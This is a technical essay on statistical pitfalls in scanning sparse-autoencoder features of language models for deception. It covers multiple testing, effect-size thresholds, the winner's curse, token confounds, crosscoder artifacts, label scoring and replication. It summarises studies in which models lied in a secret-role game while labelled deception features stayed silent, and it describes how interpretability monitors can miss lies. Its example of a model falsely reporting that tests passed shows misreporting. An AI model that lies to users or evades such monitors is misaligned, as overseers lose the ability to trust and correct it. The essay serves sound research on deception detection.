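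The method also allows adaptive sampling, where the researcher focuses on interventions that seem likely to expose a failure. A plain average would then describe the chosen interventions rather than the intended mixture. Asiaee corrects this by drawing some interventions from the intended mixture and giving less weight to those the researcher oversampled. In the experiments, 70% came from the intended mixture, so no result could count for more than 1/0.7 (about 1.43) times its normal weight.

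Adaptive sampling did not always reduce the number of tests needed. In one experiment, Asiaee tested a simplified version of a digit-recognition network that kept 256 of the 512 neurons in one layer. Certifying that it matched the original at least 90% of the time took 64 tests with ordinary sampling and 131 with adaptive sampling. Adaptive sampling is good at finding failures because it targets them, but it is inefficient when failures are rare.

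These guarantees apply to a single quantity chosen in advance. To scan many components, Asiaee recommends a Bonferroni correction for now and names e-value methods for false discovery rate control as the next step. With betting, a Bonferroni correction for 32,768 features means each bet must reach 655,360 instead of 20, but this takes only about 4.5 times as many tests per feature if the money grows at a steady rate.

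A certified result also depends on which interventions the researcher chooses and how agreement is measured. In the digit-recognition experiments, Asiaee swapped some activations between pairs of images and compared the simplified network's answers with the original's. When each activation had a 10% chance of being swapped, the version with 256 neurons matched the original about 99% of the time. At 50%, it matched about 69% of the time, and none of the simplified networks could be certified at 90%. Also at 50%, one network scored 0.67 when Asiaee counted matching answers and 0.58 on a measure that compared predicted probabilities, and the two confidence intervals did not overlap.

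## How large must a difference be before it matters?

A scan can control its error rate and still return features whose differences are too small to be useful. With 10,000 transcripts in each group, a feature passes a Bonferroni correction for 32,768 tests once its measured d reaches about 0.068, compared with 0.30 when each group has 500. If the scores follow bell curves, a feature with a d of 0.068 scores higher on a random deceptive transcript than on a random honest one only 51.9% of the time.

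In simulated data from *Addressing threats to validity in large dataset research*, p-values fell steadily as the total sample grew from 100 to 9,000, even though the true d was always 0.15. By the usual formula, a typical p-value would drop from about 0.45 to about 10⁻¹² over that range.

In a language model, almost every feature probably differs slightly between any two collections of text. Suppose the true values of d across the 32,768 features follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05, so that 95% are between −0.1 and 0.1. About five features would pass Bonferroni with 500 transcripts per group, and about 6,200 would pass with 10,000 per group. False discovery rate control would keep them too, because the differences are real.

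A high count of significant components can also come from a small sample. In *Atomic Literary Styling*, Enkhbayar (2025) compared the activations of 32,768 neurons in GPT-2 Medium on Herman Melville's story *Bartleby, the Scrivener* and on imitations by GPT-4. He reports that 27,122 neurons (83%) differed significantly at p < 0.05, with only 156 chunks of Melville and 153 of imitation. Chance would account for about 1,600. But the chunks overlap and come from a single story, which makes the p-values too small, and Melville's text differs from the imitations in many ways besides literary quality.

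Effect sizes would be more informative than statistical significance, but the paper gives conflicting figures. The largest d is about 1.4 in its text but 3.12 in its tables. In the tables, 853 neurons (2.6%) had a d above 1 or below −1, far fewer than the 27,122 that were significant.

### Three measures of effect size

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) ranked features with three measures. Each measure uses one number per text, the feature's highest activation on any token.

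- **Cohen's d** is the full name of d, the difference in averages divided by the spread within a group. With groups of equal size, that spread is √((s₁² + s₂²)/2), where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two groups.
- **The area under the ROC curve (AUC)** is the probability that the feature scores higher on a random text with the concept than on a random text without it, counting ties as half. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for none. The ROC curve plots the share of concept texts that a cutoff catches against the share of other texts that it wrongly flags, for every possible cutoff.
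- **The activation-frequency ratio** is the share of concept texts in which the feature is active at all, divided by the same share for the other texts. Researchers usually add a small number to each count to avoid dividing by zero.

For bell curves with equal spread, d and AUC carry the same information, and a d of 1 corresponds to an AUC of 0.76. But most SAE features are silent on most texts, and the three measures can then disagree sharply. This table shows four invented features, with 500 transcripts per group and one added to each count for the ratio:

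| Feature | d | AUC | Frequency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active at strength 1 in 25 deceptive transcripts and no honest ones | 0.32 | 0.525 | 26 |
| The same, but one of the 25 activations is 50 | 0.09 | 0.525 | 26 |
| Active at strength 1 in 3 deceptive transcripts and no honest ones | 0.11 | 0.503 | 4 |
| Active in every transcript, with averages one standard deviation apart | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1 |

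The first feature never gives a false alarm in this sample, but its AUC is barely above 0.5 because the 475 deceptive transcripts in which it is inactive tie with all the honest ones. A feature that is active in a share p of the concept texts and in no others can't have an AUC above 0.5 + p/2, so ranking by AUC pushes rare features towards the middle of the list.

Cohen's d is sensitive to extreme values. In the second row, one very strong activation on a deceptive transcript cuts d by more than two-thirds, because it increases the spread much more than the average. Bioconductor's *Chapter 6 Marker detection, redux*, part of a guide to free genomics software, gives a similar example with genes. It also notes that AUC can't go above 1, so two markers that both separate the groups perfectly get the same AUC, even if one is better.

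The frequency ratio works well for features that switch on only for the concept, but it ignores how active they are, so it shows no difference for the last feature in the table. Bioconductor gives the example of the gene GCG, a known marker of one type of pancreatic cell. GCG would rank low on this measure because nearly every other cell in the data also shows some GCG activity. The ratio is also unstable when counts are small. The third feature has a ratio of 4, but three transcripts would all fall in the same group by chance about a quarter of the time.

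### Why geneticists require a minimum fold change

Geneticists faced the same choice between significance and size. A gene's fold change is its average activity in one group divided by its average in the other. *Testing significance relative to a fold-change threshold is a TREAT* (McCarthy and Smyth, 2009) reports that the earliest studies of gene activity used fold change alone, typically with a cutoff of two. This ignored how much each gene's activity varied, so researchers turned to significance tests, which could select genes with arbitrarily small changes. Many then required both a minimum fold change and a small p-value. One study described in the paper used a fold change of at least 1.5 and a corrected p-value below 0.05, while another accepted a fold change of 1.3 and a p-value below 0.2.

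Researchers often apply the two cutoffs with a volcano plot, which shows each gene's estimated effect on the horizontal axis and the strength of the evidence on the vertical axis. They keep the genes in the top corners. However, adding the effect-size cutoff can break the Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee if it removes a larger share of the true hits than of the false ones.

*Inflated false discovery rate due to volcano plots* (Ebrahimpoor and Goeman, 2021) explains why selecting genes with large estimated effects can raise the false discovery rate. An estimated effect can be large because the true effect is large or because the measurements are noisy. Selecting large estimates therefore also selects noisy genes, and most of these, like most genes, have no real effect.

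They tested this on blood samples from children with a *Shigella* infection and healthy children. They repeatedly drew six children from each group for the analysis and used the other 37 to decide which genes really differed. They then shuffled the remaining genes' values so that those genes had no real link to infection. In one run, 546 genes were significant, and 420 of those also had a large estimated effect. About 17% of the 420 were false discoveries, compared with an expected 4.5%. The gene with the largest estimated effect was a false discovery in 16% of 1,000 runs.

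Filtering does not always inflate the false discovery rate. *Filtering, FDR and power* reports simulations in which some combinations of methods kept the rate at its target. In an SAE scan, the risk depends on which measure the researcher filters by. Filtering by the raw difference in activation favours features with large, erratic activations, much like the noisy genes. Filtering by d after an ordinary t-test with equal groups is safer, because d is then the test statistic divided by √(n/2). The filter is therefore equivalent to a stricter p-value cutoff, which doesn't inflate the error rate.

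Other methods let the researcher filter freely after seeing the results. Ebrahimpoor and Goeman recommend one that limits the share of false discoveries in every possible subset at once. For the 420 genes, it estimated that 12% were false, with a range from 0% to 76%, so this freedom comes with a very loose limit. E-closure, which de Heide describes in a 2026 article, uses e-values for groups of hypotheses to produce several valid lists. The researcher can choose the list with the largest effects and keep the guarantee.

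### Testing against a minimum effect

A filter on measured d can preserve the false discovery rate and still give no confidence that the true effects are above the cutoff. Suppose the researcher keeps features with a measured d above 0.2. A feature whose true d is exactly 0.2 will pass about half the time, and many features whose true d is just below 0.2 will pass too.

McCarthy and Smyth's solution is to put the minimum effect into the null hypothesis. Their method, TREAT (t-tests relative to a threshold), replaces the usual null hypothesis β = 0, where β is the true difference, with

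H₀: |β| ≤ τ

where τ is the smallest difference that could be of interest. To reject this hypothesis, the data must show that the true difference is larger than τ in one direction or the other. If b is the measured difference and s its standard error, the p-value is

p = P(T > (|b| − τ)/s) + P(T > (|b| + τ)/s)

where T follows the t distribution. This treats the true difference as lying at the edge of the null range, where rejection is easiest, so the p-value is slightly conservative. With τ = 0, the formula gives the ordinary two-sided test.

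The same calculation works approximately for d, whose standard error is about √(2/n) when effects are small. With n = 500 transcripts per group, the standard error is 0.063. A feature with a measured d of 0.30 then has a p-value of about 0.000002 when tested against zero, but 0.057 when tested against a minimum of 0.2. The researcher can be almost certain that the difference is real, but not confident that it is larger than 0.2.

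Tiny effects no longer pass just because the sample is large. Under Bonferroni with τ = 0.2, a feature needs a measured d of about 0.50 with 500 transcripts per group and 0.27 with 10,000. The required d never falls below 0.2, however large the sample. This test would almost certainly flag no features in the earlier example with 6,200 tiny but significant differences.

Showing that an effect is larger than τ takes much more data than showing that it isn't zero. For a feature with a true d of 0.3, a Bonferroni-corrected test with 80% power requires about 700 transcripts per group to show that d isn't zero, and about 6,100 per group to show that d is larger than a τ of 0.2.

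McCarthy and Smyth compared TREAT with five other ways of ranking genes. In one comparison they used 99 repeated measurements of the same two cell types, analysing two at a time and using the other 97 to establish which genes changed at least twofold. TREAT identified these genes with the highest AUC, 0.983. Their improved t-test against zero scored 0.972 and the ordinary t-test 0.785. Fold change alone scored 0.982, so TREAT ranked the genes only slightly better than fold change did. Its main advantage over fold change is that it gives valid p-values, which the researcher can correct with Bonferroni or Benjamini–Hochberg.

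Minimum-effect tests are still in use. *edgeR v4* describes sequencing-analysis software that includes one based on TREAT. It warns that separate fold-change cutoffs tend to favour genes with low activity. A few transcripts can produce a large ratio in such genes, much as a few activations can in rarely active SAE features.

### The winner's curse

Selecting features by their scores also exaggerates their effects. Suppose ten features all have a true d of 0.18, and chance spreads the measured values:

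0.08, 0.11, 0.13, 0.15, 0.17, 0.19, 0.21, 0.23, 0.25, 0.28

The average of the ten is 0.18, which is correct. But if the researcher reports only features above 0.20, the four that pass average about 0.24, which is a third too high. Each measurement was unbiased, but the cutoff kept only those that chance had pushed upward, an effect geneticists call the winner's curse.

van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, proved that the relative exaggeration grows as power falls. They also proved that when power is below 50%, the usual confidence interval for a significant result contains the true value less often than it should.

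Correcting for multiple tests makes the exaggeration worse, because a stricter cutoff lowers power. In the running example, with 500 transcripts per group and a true d of 0.18, features that pass an uncorrected cutoff of 0.05 have an average measured d of about 0.20. Those that pass the Bonferroni cutoff average about 0.33, nearly twice the true value.

*The projack* describes a psoriasis study that tested 480,000 genetic variants in 1,350 patients and 1,400 other people. A follow-up with 5,000 people in each group remeasured ten of the most significant variants, and all ten had weaker effects than the first study had estimated. The variant with the largest initial effect weakened comparatively little, so a high-ranking effect isn't always greatly exaggerated.

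An exaggerated estimate can make a real feature look false later. A researcher who believes that d is 0.33 would plan a follow-up with about 145 transcripts per group to get 80% power at the 0.05 level. If the true d is 0.18, the power is only about 33%, so about two out of three such follow-ups would fail to detect the difference.

**Shrinkage** corrects the estimates by pulling them towards zero. If the true effects follow a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation A, and each measurement has standard error s, the best estimate is the measured d multiplied by A²/(A² + s²). With A = 0.05 and 500 transcripts per group, a measured d of 0.30 shrinks to about 0.12. With 10,000 per group, the measurement is more precise, so the same d shrinks only to 0.28.

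A single bell curve poorly describes a scan in which a few features have strong effects and the rest have almost none. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* (Forde, Hemani and Ferguson, 2023) describes more flexible methods. One estimates the amount of shrinkage from the distribution of all the z-scores, but its estimates are unreliable at the extremes, where the hits are. A simpler one converts each feature's Benjamini–Hochberg-corrected p-value back into an effect size. If a feature with a measured d of 0.30 ranked fifth in the running scan, its corrected p-value would be about 0.014, which corresponds to a d of about 0.16.

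Forde and colleagues tested several corrections on simulated data and on data on body mass index, height and type 2 diabetes. The widely used methods that correct each variant separately tended to perform poorly. They adjust for the cutoff but not for the ranking, which also favours lucky measurements.

**Re-estimation on held-out data** needs no assumptions about how effects are distributed. The researcher selects features using one set of transcripts and measures their effects on another. Luck in the first set doesn't carry over to the second, so the new estimates are unbiased if the researcher reports all of them. Picking the best features again using the second set's estimates would bring back the winner's curse.

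Splitting an existing dataset reduces statistical power. In the running example with a true d of 0.24, halving each group to 250 transcripts would cut the Benjamini–Hochberg rule's real hits from about 50 to five or six. Generating new transcripts avoids this loss and is usually much cheaper than recruiting new patients.

### Who sets the threshold?

Jacob Cohen, the psychologist d is named after, suggested 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 as rough guides to small, medium and large effects in behavioural research. Researchers have since applied these values to model features. Ma and colleagues, for instance, used them to classify how strongly inserted tokens activate a feature.

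The cutoffs have no special meaning there, partly because d depends on how the researcher designs the scan. If all the transcripts come from one template, scores may vary less within each group, and halving that spread doubles d if the difference in activation stays the same. Switching from average to peak activation also changes d. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which uses d to compare sets of training runs, notes that d measures how cleanly the sets separate, "not how much the difference matters", so it also gives the raw differences.

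A large d doesn't guarantee a useful detector either. Suppose a feature has a d of 0.8 and its scores follow a bell curve. If the researcher sets an alarm that goes off on 1% of honest transcripts, it will catch only about 6% of deceptive ones. The first feature in the earlier table has a d of just 0.32, but it catches 5% of deceptive transcripts with no false alarms among 500 honest ones.

The threshold should depend on what the researcher will do with the hits. A low threshold makes sense if the researcher will test them by ablation, since that can eliminate weak candidates. If a feature will monitor a deployed model, the researcher could instead require a minimum detection rate at an acceptable rate of false alarms. Comparing two batches of honest transcripts from different prompts would also show how large a d can arise without deception.

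McCarthy and Smyth advise setting τ low and treating it as the level below which a gene is definitely not interesting, rather than the level above which it is interesting. They suggest a change of about 10% for genes, or more when an experiment changes a large share of them. Whoever chooses the threshold should do so before seeing the scores. Otherwise, a developer could raise it to report few dangerous features, or a critic could lower it to report many.

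Researchers can also report results so that readers can apply their own threshold. *Topconfects* ranks genes by the largest effect-size threshold that each one passes at a chosen false discovery rate. For a single feature with a measured d of 0.30 and 500 transcripts per group, the 95% lower limit is about 0.196, so the feature passes a reader's threshold of 0.1 but not 0.2.

These limits need adjusting when the researcher reports them only for the hits. If the rule keeps 55 of 32,768 features at q = 0.10, each interval needs a confidence level of 1 − 55 × 0.10/32,768, or about 99.98%, instead of 95%. If the features are independent, this keeps the expected share of reported intervals that miss the true value to at most 10%. It also widens the margin on each side of d from about 0.12 to 0.24.

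## Does a hit track the concept or something that accompanies it?

Correcting for multiple tests does not remove confounds, because the differences behind them are real. Nor does requiring a minimum effect size, since a confounded feature can be among the strongest in the scan. Confounds can come from the texts, the training of the dictionary, or the labels.

### Reasoning features that respond to a few words

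Ma and colleagues tested features that appear to represent reasoning. They took 1,000 passages of step-by-step reasoning and 1,000 of ordinary web text, each up to 64 tokens long, and looked for features that behaved differently on the two. They did this in 22 configurations covering six open models, several layers and two reasoning datasets. In nearly all of them, the candidates were the top 100 features by Cohen's d. Each candidate also needed a d of at least 0.3, an AUC of at least 0.6 and a Bonferroni-corrected p-value of at most 0.01. The average d ranged from 0.60 to 1.04, so these hits are very unlikely to be due to chance.

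The researchers next tested each feature by token injection. They found the words and short phrases on which it was most active and inserted a few of them into web text. They compared 500 altered passages with 500 unaltered ones, tried eight ways of inserting the words, and kept the strongest result. If the feature's activation rose by a d of at least 0.2, they classified it as at least weakly token-driven. Keeping the best of eight results biases the test only slightly towards a positive finding, because with 500 passages in each group, a feature that did not respond to the inserted words would reach 0.2 by chance less than 1% of the time.

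In the 14 main configurations, 45% to 90% of the candidates were token-driven to some degree. In the other eight, the range was 43% to 96%. These totals combine strong and weak responses, as four of the configurations that used mathematical reasoning show:

| Model and layer | Large effect (d ≥ 0.8) | Medium (0.5–0.8) | Small (0.2–0.5) | Little or no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 27 | 66% | 9% | 14% | 11% |
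| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 | 37% | 18% | 28% | 17% |
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22 | 23% | 6% | 16% | 55% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 13 | 2% | 18% | 36% | 44% |

A small effect shows that the words contribute to a feature's activation but may not fully explain it. In the Gemma 3 12B configuration, injecting the words raised average activation from 417 to 550, almost the 558 measured on real reasoning. But a few very high values dominate those averages. The median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 for reasoning, so the words accounted for about a third of the gap in medians.

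### Searching for counterexamples

Ma and colleagues then took up to 20 features per configuration that had not responded to injection, and had Google's Gemini 3 Pro try to prove that they were not reasoning features. The search had four steps:

1. Gemini read the passages that most activated the feature and proposed a pattern that might explain them.
2. It wrote texts that contained the pattern but no reasoning. A text counted as a false positive if it activated the feature at more than half the highest level seen on reasoning.
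3. It reworded the most activating reasoning passages while keeping their meaning. A reworded passage counted as a false negative if activation fell below 5% of that highest level.
4. It repeated the process for up to ten rounds, stopping once it had three false positives and three false negatives.

In its final verdicts, Gemini judged none of the 248 features from the main configurations or the 126 from the others to be genuine reasoning features. One feature in Gemma 3 4B was active on a plan for explaining how AI writes image captions, but also on directions for tourists walking to a ruined temple. Both used the same construction, in which someone who wants to do something needs to "first" take one step and "then" another. The feature was inactive when Gemini reworded the plan without this construction.

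Zero passes out of 374 features is a less decisive result than it sounds. The search needs only three false positives and three false negatives to reject a feature, so it can reject a detector that is usually right. Because no feature passed, the experiment also can't show how often the procedure would accept a feature that does track reasoning. Some of the counterexamples are debatable too, such as a text labeled non-reasoning that contains a plan for critiquing a novel.

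Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features selected by contrasting two sets of texts. Reasoning might be spread across many features, or one feature might respond to both a verbal cue and the reasoning that comes with it. Still, a feature for reasoning in general should rank highly on both reasoning datasets. In the Gemma 3 models, the top-100 feature lists for the two datasets shared only 11 to 32 features.

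### Why sparse dictionaries may favour surface cues

The study also gives a mathematical reason to expect this problem. In its simplified model, the activation on a reasoning passage is

h = a v₁ + b g

where v₁ is the direction of a cue that appears in nearly all reasoning passages, such as the word "wait", and a is its strength. The term g stands for everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to another. It is spread randomly over k − 1 other directions, and b is its overall strength.

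The SAE describes h with one number per direction, and training adds a penalty of λ times the total size of those numbers. The best solution then moves each number towards zero by λ/2, or to exactly zero if it is smaller than λ/2.

Suppose the cue and the reasoning are equally strong (a = b = 1), the reasoning is spread over 100 directions, and λ is 0.4. The SAE shrinks every number toward zero by 0.2, so the cue's number falls from 1 to 0.8. The reasoning's 100 numbers have a typical size of 0.1, so about 95% of them become zero. Measured by squared size, the SAE keeps 64% of the cue and about 1% of the reasoning. If the reasoning were spread over more directions, the SAE would keep even less of it.

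The model assumes that the SAE already has the right directions, so it leaves out how real SAEs learn them. It shows that a penalty on activations can favour simple cues, but not how often this happens in practice.

### The same test for deception

A researcher could test the hits from a deception scan in a similar way:

1. Find the words on which each hit is most active, such as "secretly" or "trust me".
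2. Insert them into honest transcripts. Insert other, equally common words into copies of the same transcripts, to check whether any insertion would have the same effect.
3. Collect honest texts about deception, such as a news report on fraud or an accurate explanation of phishing.
4. Collect lies in plain language, such as "Yes, all the tests passed" from a model that never ran them.
5. Compare identical statements that are true in one transcript and false in another.

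The last comparison is the hardest for a word detector to pass, because the statement has the same wording in both cases. The transcripts differ earlier, for example in a log that shows whether the tests ran. The logs should vary in wording, because otherwise the feature might just respond to the word "failed".

Someone who has not seen the activations should check which texts are deceptive. The researcher also needs a fresh set of texts to estimate error rates, because a search guided by activations is designed to find failures. If a feature is active on 80% of honest texts about fraud and 10% of plainly worded lies, it mostly detects the topic. If the figures are 5% and 60%, it could be useful despite its errors.

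### Features that only seem to be new

Some scans compare two models instead of two sets of texts. A researcher may want to know which features a model gained when its developer fine-tuned it into a chatbot, since fine-tuning can introduce problems such as sycophancy. One tool for this is a crosscoder, a dictionary trained on both models at once. Each feature has a single activation but two directions, one for reconstructing each model's activations. If the direction for the original ("base") model has zero length, the feature appears to be "chat-only".

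*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) found that many of these apparently chat-only features are present in both models. It traced the error to the L1 training loss, which penalises each feature's activation multiplied by the combined length of its two directions. This loss can create false chat-only features in two ways.

- **Complete shrinkage** happens when a concept is weaker in the base model. The arithmetic resembles the earlier example. If the concept has a strength of 1 in the chat model and 0.15 in the base model, and the penalty removes 0.2 from each, the base direction shrinks to zero.
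- **Latent decoupling** happens when the crosscoder represents a shared concept with different features in each model. One shared feature with two directions of length 1 has a penalty of 2 at an activation of 1. A chat-only feature and a base-only feature, each with a length of 1, also have a total penalty of 2, so training has no reason to prefer the shared feature.

Testing the features on more text would not reveal either error, because the loss produces the zero regardless of sample size.

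Minder and colleagues diagnosed the errors with a method they call latent scaling. They take a supposedly chat-only feature, calculate what multiple of it best fits the base model's activations, and divide that multiple by the one that best fits the chat model's activations. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. To tell the two errors apart, they calculate the ratio separately for the part of the activations that the crosscoder reconstructed and the part it missed. Shrinkage leaves traces of the feature in the missed part, and decoupling leaves them in the reconstructed part.

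The researchers tested the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The L1 crosscoder produced 3,176 chat-only features, but most were not truly chat-specific, because their ratio was at least 0.2 for the missed part or 0.5 for the reconstructed part. The researchers then trained a crosscoder with a different loss, BatchTopK, which limits how many features can be active and does not penalise the lengths of their directions. Representing a shared concept twice therefore uses two of the limited active features instead of one. By the same test, most of this crosscoder's chat-only features were chat-specific.

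A further experiment supported the diagnosis. The researchers added features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the rest of the chat model, and measured the gap between the resulting predictions and the real chat model's. With BatchTopK, the half of the candidates that looked most chat-specific by direction length closed 50% of the gap over the first nine tokens, and the other half closed 6%. With the L1 loss, the half that looked more chat-specific did no better than the other half.

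The tests covered only the middle layers of small models. A crosscoder also can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that has started activating on different text.

A crosscoder can also make the opposite error and treat features as shared when they are not. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares a dense model with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. The standard crosscoder overestimated how much these very different models shared, and some of its "shared" features pointed in exactly opposite directions in the two models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) proposes reserving some features for each model before training. But a reserved feature is exclusive by design, so its exclusivity is not evidence that only one model has the concept. A shared concept could still take up one reserved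 feature in each model, and latent scaling could check for this.

### Labels written by a language model

When a language model writes the labels, a second model usually scores each label by using it to predict the feature's behaviour. In simulation scoring, the second model predicts the activation on every token. In detection, it picks out the passages that activate the feature, and in fuzzing, it checks whether marked tokens fit the label.

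Labels based on the strongest examples can be misleading. The forum post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that when the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is active, it is usually on text that Anthropic's scoring rated irrelevant to the bridge. The label fits only very strong activations, which the post estimates by eye to be under 10% of the total. One commenter replied that strong activations matter more, because removing weak ones has less effect on the model's predictions. But if a monitor raised an alarm whenever the feature was active, most of its alarms would be false.

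A label can also be too broad and still score well. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a unit that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an explanation covering every use of "stop" got a high score. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) addresses the related problem of one label fitting many features. It proposes testing whether a judge can use the label to tell texts that activate the feature from texts that activate only a similar one. If "deceptive language" described 50 features equally well, it would fail this test for all of them.

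The test passages themselves may reveal the answer. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined stored fuzzing tests for 500 features of GPT-2 small. In 91% of the activating passages, the feature activated most strongly on the middle token. A rule that ignored the label and answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked scored 97.9%, compared with 83.8% for language models that read the label. Chen had to reconstruct which tokens the tests had marked, but the rule still scored 88.0% when some of the marks were placed at random. The language models showed little sign of using this shortcut in the few cases that could reveal it, so their scores may not be inflated. Chen recommends reporting the best score possible without the label and checking that a shuffled label scores worse than the real one.

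Scores for individual features also depend heavily on which activating passages the researcher samples. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, repeated the scoring with different random samples. In Pythia-160M, the choice of sample accounted for 59% of the variation in simulation scores, while the design of the SAE accounted for less than 7%. Average scores were fairly stable, but on three of the four measures, the ten best-scoring features from one sample overlapped with those from another about as much as expected by chance. A high score for a single "deception" label could therefore be due to the random choice of passages.

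### Choosing the best of several labels

Generating several labels for a feature and keeping the one with the highest score causes the winner's curse again. Suppose ten labels all have a true accuracy of 70%, and a researcher scores each on 50 passages. If their errors are independent, the highest-scoring one will appear about 80% accurate. Labels scored on the same passages tend to share some errors, which reduces the exaggeration but doesn't remove it.

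The simplest remedy is to rescore the winning label on new passages. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) describes a statistical correction that works even when the candidates' scores depend on one another in unknown ways. This correction could help when too few passages activate a feature to set some aside.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses one set of articles to write feature labels and another to test them, with about 500,000 tokens in each set. Two language models write labels, and each tests the other's. The tests include passages that activate a similar feature but not the labeled one, which makes it harder for a vague label to pass.

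Labels can also come with a measure of uncertainty. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) repeatedly resamples the data, relabels the neuron each time, and reports a set of candidate concepts that contains the right one with a guaranteed probability. A set containing "deception", "fiction" and "negotiation" would represent the evidence more fairly than a single label.

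### Texts that should activate the feature but don't

A feature may miss most deception even if every passage that activates it involves deception. The post on Claude's features suggests checking for such misses by searching a large collection of text for "Golden Gate Bridge" and seeing how often the feature is active on the phrase. For broader concepts, *SAEExplainer* (2026) has a language model write varied sentences that fit the label, then tests whether they activate the feature. If they don't, the problem could be either the label or the feature.

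Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) avoid this ambiguity in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* by leaving out the label. They gave a language model 15 passages that activated a feature, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new passages activated the feature. In a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B, 82 of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores (6%) were active on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer.

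Ten texts per feature is a small sample. A feature that responds to 70% of similar texts would score 50% or less about 15% of the time, so some of the 82 probably have higher true response rates than their scores. But badly written texts do not explain all the failures. In a blinded check of 62 texts that had failed to activate their feature, people rated 79% "indistinguishable" from the originals, compared with 83% for passages that did activate it.

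The 6% figure may not apply to dangerous concepts. Tian and colleagues excluded features with fewer than 15 activating passages in two million tokens, and features that often became inactive when those passages were shortened. Together, these rules removed about four-fifths of the sampled features, and they would exclude most features for rare, specialised knowledge. Average sensitivity was also lower in larger dictionaries. One known cause is absorption, in which a general feature such as "mathematics" stays inactive when a more specific one such as "algebra" is active. A general deception feature might likewise miss kinds of deception that have their own features.

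### Deception features during a lie

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested whether features labelled "deception" are active when a model lies. They adapted a party game in which players belong to secret teams. The model read a transcript of five invented rounds that cast it as the hidden leader of the Fascist team. Other players then asked which team it was on, and it could win by claiming to be a Liberal. All 38 models in the study lied at least once.

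For Google's Gemma 2, the researchers looked up features whose automatic labels related to deception. Four of them, labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts", were inactive in most of the lies. Only a feature for secrecy was reliably active. But the game is about secret roles, so this feature might also be active when a player tells the truth. Casting the model as a Liberal in the same transcript would test this, because the statement "I am a Liberal" would then be true.

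The team also adjusted more than 100 features in Llama 3.3 70B, many with labels related to deception. Turning down individual deception features did not stop the model from lying, although turning down a feature for bananas did stop it from mentioning bananas. However, suppressing three features at once occasionally prevented the lie, but made the text much less coherent. Turning up a feature for people falling for tricks could also make the model lie when it otherwise would not.

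DeLeeuw and colleagues call their findings preliminary. They ran between 2 and 30 trials per model, too few to draw statistical conclusions about most of the models. The prompt told models to play "ruthlessly to win", so the lies were not spontaneous. Some models were compressed, which may change how their features behave, and the results may not apply to other dictionaries. The researchers selected features by their labels, so they may have missed an unlabelled or mislabelled feature that tracks lying. The labels may accurately describe text about deception, but a simple false claim about one's team may not resemble such text.

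In a second experiment, the team ignored feature labels and compared activations across 149 prompts that tempted Llama models to trade on inside information. The activations did separate responses that made the trade from those that refused. But the features that differed most had labels such as "financial trading transactions" and "trade execution code patterns". These features would probably be active whenever a model makes a trade, legal or not. Adding prompts in which the trade is legal would show whether any of the features respond to the wrongdoing.

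## Does a hit recur in new data, a retrained dictionary or another model?

A feature can pass a corrected test, have a large effect and carry an accurate label, yet depend on the transcripts, dictionary or model that the researcher used. The researcher can check by changing these and looking for the feature again. Geneticists made such checks routine after other teams failed to reproduce a long series of findings.

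### Candidate genes for depression

Before whole-genome scans became cheap, geneticists studied candidate genes, chosen from theories about a disease's biology. The most popular candidate for depression was the serotonin transporter gene, SLC6A4. Early studies linked one variant of it to depression, but attempts to replicate them gave inconsistent results. Some researchers then proposed that the variant mattered only after stressful life events, and others proposed that a different variant in the gene was responsible. Each proposal kept the gene a candidate and gave researchers many more tests to run.

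In a review of 103 studies from 2000 to 2009 on how candidate genes interact with the environment, 96% of new findings were significant, compared with 27% of replication attempts. The median sample was 345 people, and the replication attempts that failed had larger samples than those that succeeded.

In 2019, a team tested 18 candidate genes for depression, each studied in at least ten earlier papers, in samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people. The team registered its main analyses in advance and found no clear evidence that any variant it tested was associated with depression, either alone or in combination with experiences such as childhood abuse. As a group, the 18 genes were no more strongly associated with depression than other genes.

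The earlier studies were far too small. The strongest variant in a recent genome-wide study of depression raises the odds by about 4%, and detecting it with 80% power at the 0.05 level takes about 34,100 people. With 345 people, power would be about 6%, barely above the 5% false positive rate, and about a fifth of the significant results would show an effect in the wrong direction.

Similarly, if a deception feature fails on new transcripts, the researcher can avoid accepting the failure by deciding that the feature responds only to deception under pressure, or by switching to another feature with a similar label.

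### What geneticists count as a replication

In *What constitutes replication of a genotype–phenotype association* (2007), a working group of the US National Cancer Institute and the National Human Genome Research Institute blamed failed replications on small samples, poorly matched patients and controls, and inconsistent definitions of illness, which some researchers altered until a result became significant. Some apparent confirmations were new findings. For example, follow-up studies of the gene DTNBP1 were presented as confirming its link to schizophrenia, but they reported different risk variants from the original study.

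Slides from NHGRI list the group's criteria, which include the same variant, the same direction of effect and, preferably, a joint analysis of the old and new data. Most of the group's norms have a direct equivalent for model components:

| Norm in genetics | Equivalent for a scan |
|---|---|
| A new and large enough sample | Transcripts from new prompts, with enough of them to detect the expected effect |
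| The same definition of the illness | The same definition of deception |
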